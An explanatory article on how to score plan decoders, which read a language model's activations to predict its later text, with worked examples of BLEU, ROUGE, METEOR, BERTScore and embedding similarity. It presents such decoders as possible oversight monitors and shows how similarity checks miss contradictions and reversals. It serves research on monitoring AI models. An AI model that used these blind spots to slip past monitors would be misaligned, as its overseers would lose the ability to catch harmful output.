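# How to judge whether a decoded plan matches the text a model later produced

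## What a plan decoder produces and what a match can show

A plan decoder is a method that reads the numbers inside a language model partway through a text and turns them into words describing what the model will write later. Plan decoders could help with oversight, because a monitor that could read a paragraph before the model produced it would have a chance to stop a harmful one. They are also of scientific interest, because language models write one small piece of text at a time and researchers disagree about how much of the later text is already settled inside the model when it writes the earlier text.

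The natural way to check a decoder is to let the model continue writing, then compare the decoder's output (the decoded text) with what the model wrote (the reference text). Agreement between the two can arise in several ways, some of which have little to do with the model's internal state, so it doesn't by itself show that the decoder works.

### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step picks one token, the program appends it to the prefix, and the model repeats the computation.

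Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that is carried from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into scores for the next token.

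Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the activation at the last token of the prefix can reflect the whole prefix. Decoders therefore tend to read the activation there, or at a natural boundary such as a paragraph break. The later text does not exist yet when an experimenter records the activation, so any information the activation holds about that text is something the model computed from the prefix.

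### The kinds of decoder

Early decoders predicted single tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether one activation in GPT-J-6B contained enough information to predict tokens beyond the next one. They fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activation's numbers, to predict later tokens. They also transplanted the activation into the model while it processed an unrelated phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", to see whether the model would still produce the original continuation. An activation from "Madison Square Garden is located in" should then yield "New York City". Their best method replaced the handwritten phrase with a short prompt tuned by training, and it predicted the token after next correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent token pairs. The experiments stopped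 at four tokens ahead and used only places where GPT-J-6B had correctly predicted the following token, which probably makes the accuracy figures higher. Scoring was easy because a predicted token is either right or wrong.

The transplant idea grew into a general technique, described in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). The experimenter runs a model on a source text and saves an activation, starts a second run on a different prompt, overwrites one of its activations with the saved one, and reads the output. The second prompt doesn't contain the source text, so specifics from that text have to come through the activation. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the second run's own computation after the transplant can add information the activation never held. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to whole paragraphs,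 without any training, using a nearly empty second prompt that contains only a start-of-text marker and a paragraph break. The experimenters replaced the activations at that break with ones saved from a real paragraph break in text generated by Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, then let the model write up to 128 tokens.

The same researchers built a decoder around a text autoencoder, a pair of models in which one compresses a passage into a single vector and the other writes a passage from that vector. They used the autoencoder SONAR, whose vectors contain 1,024 numbers. Using 100,000 examples, they fitted a linear map from the activations at a paragraph break to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph, and SONAR's decoder turned each predicted vector into prose. In a typical published example, Llama's next paragraph was about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The autoencoder method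 produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. The empty-context method, given the same paragraph break, produced a conference announcement with blanks for the year, place and field.

The most flexible decoders are trained verbalizers, which are language models that receive an activation and describe it in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the verbalizer's prompt, add the rescaled activation to the residual stream at those tokens, and then ask a question in plain English. Their training set of about a million examples includes questions about a model's instructions, yes/no classification tasks, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. This last task trains the verbalizer more or less directly as a plan decoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural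 Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a verbalizer without questions, alongside a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description.

These outputs differ in kind, which complicates any comparison. The empty-context and autoencoder methods produce a sample of the coming paragraph. A verbalizer may instead describe the paragraph, for instance by saying that the next line will probably end in "rabbit". That description could be correct yet share only one word with the line.

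### A running example

Suppose a model is writing a local news item. An experimenter records an activation just before the model writes the reference sentence below, and three decoders each produce a guess.

- Reference: "The bridge closed on Monday because inspectors found cracks in two cables."
- Decoded A: "Officials shut the crossing after an inspection revealed damaged cables."
- Decoded B: "The bridge stayed open on Monday because inspectors found no cracks in the cables."
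- Decoded C: "Bridges are built from steel cables and need regular maintenance."

Decoded A is a paraphrase that includes the event and the cause but omits the day and the number of cables. Decoded B repeats ten of the reference's twelve words but contradicts it on both points that matter, whether the bridge closed and whether the cables had cracks. Decoded C is on topic but contains no claims about this bridge.

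A usable score must rank A first. The order of B and C depends on what the decoder is for. Either is enough for someone who only wants to know the subject of the next sentence. For a monitor, C is useless, but B is worse because it is specific, plausible and wrong.

### Three questions

Claims about plan decoders tend to run together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Do the decoded text and the reference text match?
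2. Did the activation supply the matching content?
3. Did the model use that content when it wrote the reference text?

Decoded A matches reasonably well. But if the prefix had already reported that engineers spent the weekend examining the bridge's cables and were alarmed by what they saw, most people could guess the next sentence. So could a text-only baseline, a predictor given the prefix but no activations, and it might well produce Decoded A word for word. The match would be genuine, but it would not be evidence in favour of reading activations.

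The decoder may also use the activation only to recover the prefix, and then guess the continuation as any reader would. This is text inversion, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists among the reasons verbalizers are hard to evaluate. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the input text and no activations. It did about as well as the best verbalizers, or better, on factual questions that earlier work had used to evaluate them. Since the model computes every activation from the prefix, the question is whether the decoder read a result the model had already worked out or worked it out again for itself.

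Even if the activation passes that test, meaning it encoded the bridge closure in a way the prefix can't explain, the model may not have used that information. Activations contain a lot of information that later computation never uses, and a decoder can't distinguish it from the information the model uses.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models plan rhyming couplets. They trained probes on activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models they tested from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), the probes could often predict the rhyme word that would end the second line. Ma and Rui then swapped the line-break activation for one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions moved to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models kept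 drawing on the last word of the first line. The test was small, with five pairs of prompts and twenty samples for each, but the gap between the models is far too wide to be noise. A decoder reading the line break could therefore have identified the rhyme in all three models, even though only Gemma relied on the information at that point.

Researchers disagree about whether content the model doesn't use should count as a "plan". Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it, and they acknowledge that a strong enough probe might infer plans that aren't there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider this definition far too loose and require evidence that the representation causes the later text. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A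 probe could decode many of its future tokens, yet counting in twos takes no planning. The looser definition does little harm when the aim is only to judge a decoder, as long as nobody concludes that the model uses information just because it can be decoded.

### Why the reference text is a hard target

A failed match is ambiguous too, because the reference text is usually one random sample of what the model could have written. Pal and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-J-6B always take its most probable token, so that each prefix had exactly one continuation. Models in ordinary use sample their tokens, so if the bridge story were run again from the same prefix, the next sentence might be "The crossing has been shut since Monday" or "Repairs could last until spring", even though the recorded activation is the same in every run.

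The number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this growth with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. If the factor is B, a text of N tokens has roughly B to the power N plausible versions. At the start of an output, the paper reports a factor of around 12 for a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as low as 1.2 for an aligned model, which has been trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. A factor of 1.2 held constant over 100 tokens gives about 80 million versions of a paragraph. The factor usually falls as a text goes on, so the true number would be smaller, but the chance of reproducing one particular paragraph word for word is still low.

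Some of this variation matters more than the rest. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) took step-by-step answers to multiple-choice questions from two models with 8 billion parameters each, generated many new continuations from successive points in each answer, and recorded the final answers they reached. The mix of final answers hardly changed for long stretches, although the wording differed from run to run, but it shifted abruptly at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token. If news stories behave in a similar way, which nobody has shown, an activation recorded before a fork cannot reveal which branch the model will take, because the random draw that decides it has not happened yet.

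Pal and colleagues' best decoder was right 26% of the time when GPT-J-6B gave its own prediction a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. Some apparent decoder errors therefore occur because the model did not strongly favor any one token.

A plan can also specify a topic but leave the details open. In the poetry conference example, Cologne was wrong, but comparing it with the reference cannot show why. The activation may already have indicated Toronto and the decoder missed it, or the plan may have included a poetry conference but no city, and the decoder filled the gap. In the second case, Cologne would be a confabulation, a specific claim that the decoder's source does not support, and so would any other city. Sampling more continuations from the same prefix would help to distinguish the two cases. If Toronto appeared in nearly all of them, the plan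 included the city and the decoder failed to report it. If the continuations were spread across a dozen cities, there was no planned city to report. This test takes a lot of computing time because halving the sampling noise requires four times as many samples.

Variation between samples limits the score any decoder can be expected to reach. When Pochinkov and colleagues had Llama write the paragraph a second time from the full prefix, only 79% of the new versions shared even moderate detail with the original, according to a language model acting as judge. The score of such a second sample serves as a ceiling, and a decoder working from a single position should not have to beat it. For the same reason, Decoded C may be an accurate reading of the activation even though it matches the reference sentence poorly. If the activation held only "bridges, cables, upkeep", Decoded C would be accurate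 and Decoded A would be a lucky guess.

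## Scores that count shared words

The easiest way to compare a decoded text with its reference is to count the words they share. This needs no human rater or second model, and it gives the same result whenever the settings are the same. Researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and summarisation devised the standard scores, and people who decode text from brains or language models later adopted them. Most problems with these scores arise because a good decoded plan often doesn't share much wording with its reference, while good outputs in the original fields usually do.

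### BLEU, worked by hand

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 as a fast substitute for human evaluation of translations. BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, so "Monday" is a unigram and "closed on Monday" is a trigram.

1. For each length n, count the n-grams in the decoded text that also occur in the reference, then divide by the total number of n-grams in the decoded text. The result is the precision, p_n. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Without it, "the the the the" would have perfect unigram precision against any sentence containing "the".
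2. Take the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 up to N, usually 4.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP, because precision alone favours very short outputs. If the decoded text has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

In one line:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Scores run from 0 to 1, although translation papers often multiply them by 100 and report them in "points". For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts over all sentences before dividing.

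Decoding studies usually report BLEU-1, which uses only unigrams (single words). Standard BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words, so the score is zero if any of those precisions is zero. A decoded text that gets the meaning right may still score zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

BLEU-1 is easy to work out for the bridge story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The reference has 12 words.

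- Decoded A, the paraphrase, has 10 words, of which "the" and "cables" occur in the reference. Its precision is 0.2 and its brevity penalty is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so it scores about 0.16.
- Decoded B, the contradiction, has 14 words. Eleven of them occur in the reference, but clipping removes the second "the", which leaves 10 out of 14. There is no brevity penalty and the score is about 0.71.
- Decoded C, the general remark about bridges, has 10 words and matches only "cables". With the same penalty as A, it scores about 0.08.

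The contradiction scores more than four times as high as the paraphrase. Both A and C match "cables", and A scores higher than C only because it also matches "the".

### Word error rate, ROUGE and METEOR

Word error rate comes from speech recognition. A program lines up the two texts and counts the edits that turn one into the other. The definition in NIST's *ASR Metrics*, from the US standards institute, is:

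WER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the reference

A lower word error rate is better, and the rate can exceed 1 if the decoded text is long. The measure counts a paraphrase as a string of errors, so it suits speech, where a recording has more or less one correct transcript. Even so, human-made captions in one NIST collection had an error rate of 10.3%.

ROUGE was designed for summaries, where the worry is that something important has gone missing, so it divides by the length of the reference instead of the output. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defined several versions in 2004. The two most common are:

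ROUGE-N = matched n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. P is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the output, and R is its length divided by the length of the reference. β sets the weight on recall, and β = 1 weights P and R equally.

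METEOR is an attempt to repair BLEU. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, paired up individual words in the two texts, first by exact form, then by stem ("computer" with "computers"), then by synonym. With P as the share of output words that found a partner and R as the share of reference words that did, the original formula is:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

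A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Scattered matches produce many chunks and can halve the score.

The table gives all of these for the bridge story, using β = 1 for ROUGE-L and assuming METEOR's synonym list pairs "shut" with "closed".

| Score | A (paraphrase) | B (contradiction) | C (on topic only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
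| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (recall) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Every score puts B far ahead. METEOR also matches synonyms and word stems, but this barely helps. Synonym matching gains A one word, and stemming gains C one by pairing "bridges" with "bridge". Choosing a different overlap score or averaging several won't fix the ranking, because they all have the same defect.

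### How the scores go wrong

The low score for A is the best-known problem. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a survey of ways to measure whether a message's meaning survived transmission, still lists it as the main weakness of scores that count shared words. More references help somewhat. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for use with several reference translations, but Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) pointed out that researchers commonly used it with only one. For a plan decoder, extra references are easy to get by sampling more continuations from the same prefix. If one of them is "The crossing has been shut since Monday", A also matches "crossing" and "shut", and its BLEU-1 doubles to 0.33, while B's stays at 0.71. However, a decoded text can then get credit for matching words from continuations that are incompatible with each other.

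Negation barely lowers the score, because "no" is one word among fourteen. BLEU-1 also ignores word order, so "the gunman killed police" gets a perfect 1 against "police killed the gunman", even though it reverses who killed whom. Longer n-grams don't reliably fix this. In Lin's version of the example, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L does separate them, at 0.75 and 0.5, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that names the wrong victim.

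Function words such as "the", "in" and "because" count as much as "bridge" or "cracks". The sentence "The man stayed in bed on Sunday because of the rain" has nothing to do with the bridge, yet it matches four of the reference's words and gets a BLEU-1 of 0.33, twice that of the correct paraphrase. This gives any fluent text a substantial score for free. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, reconstructed Chinese speech from brain scans of people listening to it. For the six listeners they tabulated, the decoder's BLEU over Chinese characters was between 0.203 and 0.229. A language model that used the scans only to estimate how many characters each person had heard scored between 0.160 and 0.172. So at least 74% of each listener's score was available without decoding any content from the brain. (Evaluations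 that feed the decoder the true preceding words at each step inflate BLEU further.)

Output length also affects these scores. A verbalizer might output "Bridge closed Monday". All three words are correct, so its precision is 1, but BLEU's brevity penalty of exp(−3) lowers the score to 0.05, below that of the general remark about steel cables. ROUGE-N favors longer outputs, because extra words can add matches and can't lower the score. A decoder that always writes 128 tokens would therefore have an advantage over one that stops after a sentence. Comparisons between decoders need outputs of similar length, or at least a report of their lengths.

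Scores for single short texts are unstable. If Decoded A had begun with "Inspectors" instead of "Officials", its BLEU-1 would have risen from 0.16 to 0.25. The problem is worse at higher n. Decoded A shares no bigram with the reference, so its score is zero from BLEU-2 upwards, the same as for unrelated text. Banerjee and Lavie gave this as a reason why BLEU can be meaningless for one sentence. Smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones, removes the zeros but makes the result depend on the numbers chosen. Adding up the counts over hundreds of examples is a better way to reduce noise, but it doesn't fix the other problems, which bias the score in the same direction every time.

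Scores also depend on tokenisation, the choice of what counts as a word. If the program treats "The" and "the" as different, Decoded A loses a match and ties with C. If it counts the full stop as a token, A rises to 0.23 and C almost doubles to 0.15. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Zhang and colleagues scored characters. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes a standard BLEU tool for translation research that prints a signature recording these settings. Word error rate has similar hidden choices. When NIST's scoring program aligns two texts, it gives each insertion or deletion a penalty of 3 and each substitution a penalty of 4. Decoded A has two alignments with the same total penalty, one with 11 errors and one with 12, so its error rate could be 0.92 or 1.00.

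### The case against BLEU in translation

Most of these objections are old. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed how many different texts can get about the same BLEU score. They cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words did not form a matched bigram. The pieces can go in any order without losing a matched n-gram, so a translation with k words and b matched bigrams has at least (k − b)! arrangements that score about the same. Their example had 18 words and 10 matched bigrams, which gives 8!, or 40,320 arrangements. One begins "which will he was, when taken". Some translations in the same competition had more than 10⁷³.

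These arrangements are artificial, but Callison-Burch and colleagues also found failures in real output. According to one reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. One system's translation garbled the sentence and left out the boycott, yet it matched 27 unigrams, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and ten 4-grams. Another system's translation used "will not attend" and kept all the information, and it matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. BLEU barely distinguishes the two. Human judges gave the first translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept, and the second 5 and 4. In that competition, the system that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

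"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" considers BLEU suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system or comparing systems built on similar principles, but unsuitable for comparing systems that work in very different ways. Plan decoders can work in very different ways: some use a linear map into an autoencoder, some a transplant into an empty prompt, and some a trained verbalizer. A gap in BLEU between these decoders may mostly reflect differences in style.

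Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined how large a difference in BLEU must be to indicate a real difference in translation quality. They compared BLEU differences with differences in human ratings for 1,362 pairs of translation systems from a 2019 competition. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and gains of that size corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. Even when BLEU differed by 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. They recommended that the field stop using BLEU.

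In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5% of those on machine translation. They call this continued reliance on BLEU "metric inertia" and attribute part of it to datasets that come with a single reference text. For open-ended writing, they recommend using overlap scores only as secondary baselines, which seems right for plan decoding too.

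*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* argues that BLEU remains good at spotting poor translations and large improvements. This probably doesn't carry over to decoded plans. A low score indicates a poor translation because good translations stay fairly close to the reference wording. A good decoded plan doesn't have to stay close to the wording of the later text, so BLEU would group Decoded A with the failures.

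### What the scores are still good for

Exact matching is the right test when the exact words matter, as they do for names, numbers, dates and quoted phrases. In the poetry conference example, the decoder produced "CDF" and "2019" where the model wrote "CDI" and "2015", and a word-level count correctly treats both as wrong. A softer score can give such errors partial credit. For example, chrF, which Mathur and colleagues preferred to BLEU, counts shared runs of characters. It would give Decoded A some credit for "inspection" against "inspectors", but also for "2019" against "2015", because they share three digits.

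Counting specific details is more informative than computing BLEU over the whole text. An evaluator lists the names, numbers and distinctive phrases in the reference, removes any that already appear in the prefix so that text inversion earns no credit, and reports what fraction of the rest the decoded text contains. The fraction of names and numbers in the decoded text, excluding those in the prefix, that also occur in the reference shows how often the decoder's specifics are right.

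Long runs of shared words are worth searching for separately. Two independently written paragraphs rarely share eight consecutive words unless they are a stock phrase or a quotation. Such a run in a decoded text is either strong evidence that the decoder recovered the plan or a sign that the reference text leaked into the decoder's input or training data, and an experimenter should rule out a leak first.

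## Scores built on embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a trained model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. Scores built on embeddings can therefore give Decoded A credit for "shut" where the reference has "closed", without the synonym list that METEOR needs. These scores usually handle paraphrases better than BLEU does, but they can also be very high for a text that contradicts the reference.

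### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps the precision and recall of older scores but replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa reads each text separately and produces a vector for every token. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". A program then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of tokens, one from each text, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens can share the same match.

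Suppose the reference is "ferry sank overnight", the decoded text is "boat sank", and the similarities are these (the numbers are invented):

| Reference token | boat | sank |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| sank | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| overnight | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Recall is the average of the best value in each row, (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.72. Precision is the average of the best value in each column, (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.88. The usual summary, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), or 0.79. The two copies of "sank" score slightly below 1 because their contexts differ. "Overnight" has no counterpart in the decoded text but still scores 0.40, because the method matches every token to the most similar one available, even when the similarity is low.

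An optional weighting makes rare words count for more. A token's weight is −log of the fraction of reference sentences that contain it, so a token found in all of them has a weight of zero. If "ferry", "sank" and "overnight" had weights of 3, 2 and 1, recall would rise to (2.4 + 1.9 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.78. The weighting probably suits decoded plans, where a name matters more than "the". In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine between BERT's vectors understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. Giving frequent words less weight reduces the effect of this bias.

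BERTScore's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of individual sentences in German-to-English translations from a 2018 competition, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. The results for image captions are more relevant, since a caption, like a decoded plan, can be right in many ways. Across twelve captioning systems, BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.89 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, compared with −0.11 for precision and 0.32 for F1. Twelve systems is a small sample, but a study of plan decoders should report precision and recall separately as well as F1.

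### Rescaling

Raw BERTScores look much better than they are. The developers' package page, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, acknowledges that with RoBERTa the scores of good and bad examples are very similar, although their ranking is still correct. To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues paired up random sentences from a large collection of web text, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average score as a baseline b. A raw score x then becomes:

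rescaled score = (x − b) / (1 − b)

If unrelated texts score 0.85, a raw score of 0.88 becomes (0.88 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.20, only a fifth of the way from unrelated to identical. *bert score*, the software's documentation, includes a worked example in which a raw precision of 0.957 becomes 0.747, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

Rescaling doesn't change which of two decoders scores higher. The rescaled score also depends on which texts count as unrelated. Random web sentences have almost nothing in common, but a decoded text and the wrong reference from the same experiment often share a genre and sometimes a topic. If these wrong pairs scored 0.87, the same 0.88 would rescale to 0.08, so an experimenter should calculate b from wrong pairs in the experiment's own data.

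### One vector for a whole text

A simpler approach is to compute one vector for each text and take the cosine between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Embedding models built to compare texts usually learn from pairs of texts, with training that pulls the vectors of similar texts together and pushes those of dissimilar texts apart. The score depends on the model, but Tavakolian and colleagues point out that it also varies with the layer that supplies the vectors, how the token vectors are pooled into one, and normalisation. A paper that reports only "cosine similarity" therefore leaves most of the method unspecified.

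In *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025) used BGEScore, the cosine between the sentence vectors of the decoded text and the reference, computed with the multilingual embedding model BGE-M3. To compare it with other scores, they also converted it to a z-score by subtracting the average score of 200 texts generated from random vectors instead of brain data, then dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. The z-score measures how far a result stands out from noise, not how good the match is. If the random texts averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a text scoring 0.66 would have a z-score of 3 despite being only slightly closer to the reference.

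Guo and colleagues' results also show that the choice of score can determine which method ranks higher. Decoding from magnetic recordings of the brain (MEG) did better than decoding from fMRI scans on BLEU-1 and word error rate, but fMRI did better on BGEScore. In one published example, the text decoded from MEG had a word error rate of 0.84 and a BGEScore of 0.71, which give very different impressions of the same sentence.

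### BLEURT

A learned score comes from a model trained to predict the rating a person would give, rather than from a fixed formula for comparing vectors. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) added a layer to BERT that turns its vector for a pair of sentences into one number. Because human ratings are scarce, they first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial pairs, which they made by altering passages from Wikipedia. They masked words and let BERT fill the gaps, translated passages into another language and back, or deleted words at random. For each pair, the model learned to predict several automatic signals, including whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other. They then trained it on human ratings of translations.

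On translation data from 2017, BLEURT's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.32 for BLEU. The automatic signals used to train BLEURT included BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, so agreement between BLEURT and BERTScore about a decoder is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures.

Another concern is that BLEURT was trained on human ratings of translations, which nearly always describe the same events as the reference. A plan decoder may produce a fluent paragraph about something else. Sellam and colleagues warn that learned scores can fail when the texts differ from those in training. BLEURT's accuracy on translations is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on decoded plans, which would have to be checked against human ratings of such plans.

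### Unrelated texts can look similar

High scores for unrelated texts often come from the geometry of the vectors. In some models the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so any two point in roughly the same direction. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, an early language model. A single coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance and outweighed the differences in the others.

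Crowding vectors into a narrow cone makes cosine scores less accurate as well as harder to read. Parupudi compared 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. In the nine crowded models, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the correct labels, and removing the ten dominant directions raised this to 0.42. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, the average was 0.60, and no other simple formula did noticeably better. Most models trained specifically to produce text embeddings were in the well-spread group, so the problem mainly affects people who take vectors straight from an ordinary language model. Parupudi counts a model as crowded if its largest coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance, which is quick to check.

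A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each film a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will like the film. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the two films' vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.98. One of the training objectives that Steck and colleagues analysed does not fix this scaling, so the cosines are arbitrary.

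Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. One remedy they suggest is training models on cosine itself, which is already done for many text embedding models. For those models the objection is much weaker, and Parupudi's results suggest cosine works reasonably well. The objection is still a reason not to compare a cosine of 0.8 from one model with 0.8 from another.

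### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have similar vectors. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the only difference between two long sentences about grants was that one said funding "may" be available and the other said it "may very well" be. The cosine between their SONAR vectors was 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98.

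Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a software check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. Those rewrites scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well.

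Some embedding models seem able to represent negation, but a naive test can hide this. A reversal usually changes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them, so the test confuses differences in wording with differences in meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The model in the software check did about as well as chance. These figures are rough because the test sets had only ten pairs in each category.

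Decoded plans don't have matched wording, so many embedding models would probably still score Decoded B, the contradiction, higher than Decoded A, the paraphrase.

Embedding scores also handle numbers poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 models short phrases such as "2.5 meters" and checked whether closer quantities had closer vectors. The rank correlation with the true distances averaged 0.36, and the best model reached 0.50. Two widely used models placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". Larger models were not clearly better. A wrong number would probably affect the score even less in a paragraph than in these short phrases.

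BERTScore is also less reliable when two texts use the same words but swap who did what to whom. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where chance is 50%. BERTScore's rate was 76% on ordinary pairs of questions and 69% on pairs with swapped words, while BLEU's fell from 71% to 53%. The researchers describe BERTScore's drop as slight, and it is much smaller than BLEU's, but an error in almost one comparison in three is too many for judging individual decoded texts.

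### Topic, length and position

An embedding mixes what a text claims with its topic, style, author and length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show why this is a problem even in an ideal case, where one part of the vector, c, holds the content of interest and another part, z, holds everything else. The cosine between two texts is then:

cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

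Suppose two texts have the same z, with length 3, and their c parts have length 1. If the c parts are unrelated, the cosine is 9/10 = 0.90. If they point in opposite directions, it is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Two texts can therefore disagree about everything of interest and still score 0.80 because they share a topic. Real embeddings don't separate cleanly into z and c, which makes the problem harder to correct.

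One remedy in *The Proxy Presumption* adapts well to plan decoding. The experimenter rewrites the decoded text to remove its specific claims but keep its topic and style, scores both versions against the reference, and reports the difference. For Decoded A, the neutral version might be "Officials made an announcement about a crossing and its cables." If the score hardly falls, the original score came mostly from the topic.

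Text length affects embedding scores in two ways. A one-sentence summary and a full paragraph may have different vectors because they are different kinds of text, which could penalise a verbalizer that describes a plan briefly. Cutting the outputs of all decoders to a similar length reduces this problem. The second problem is that one wrong detail in a long passage has little effect on the vector, and matching the lengths does not fix this. Splitting both texts into sentences helps, but the evaluator must then decide which sentences to compare.

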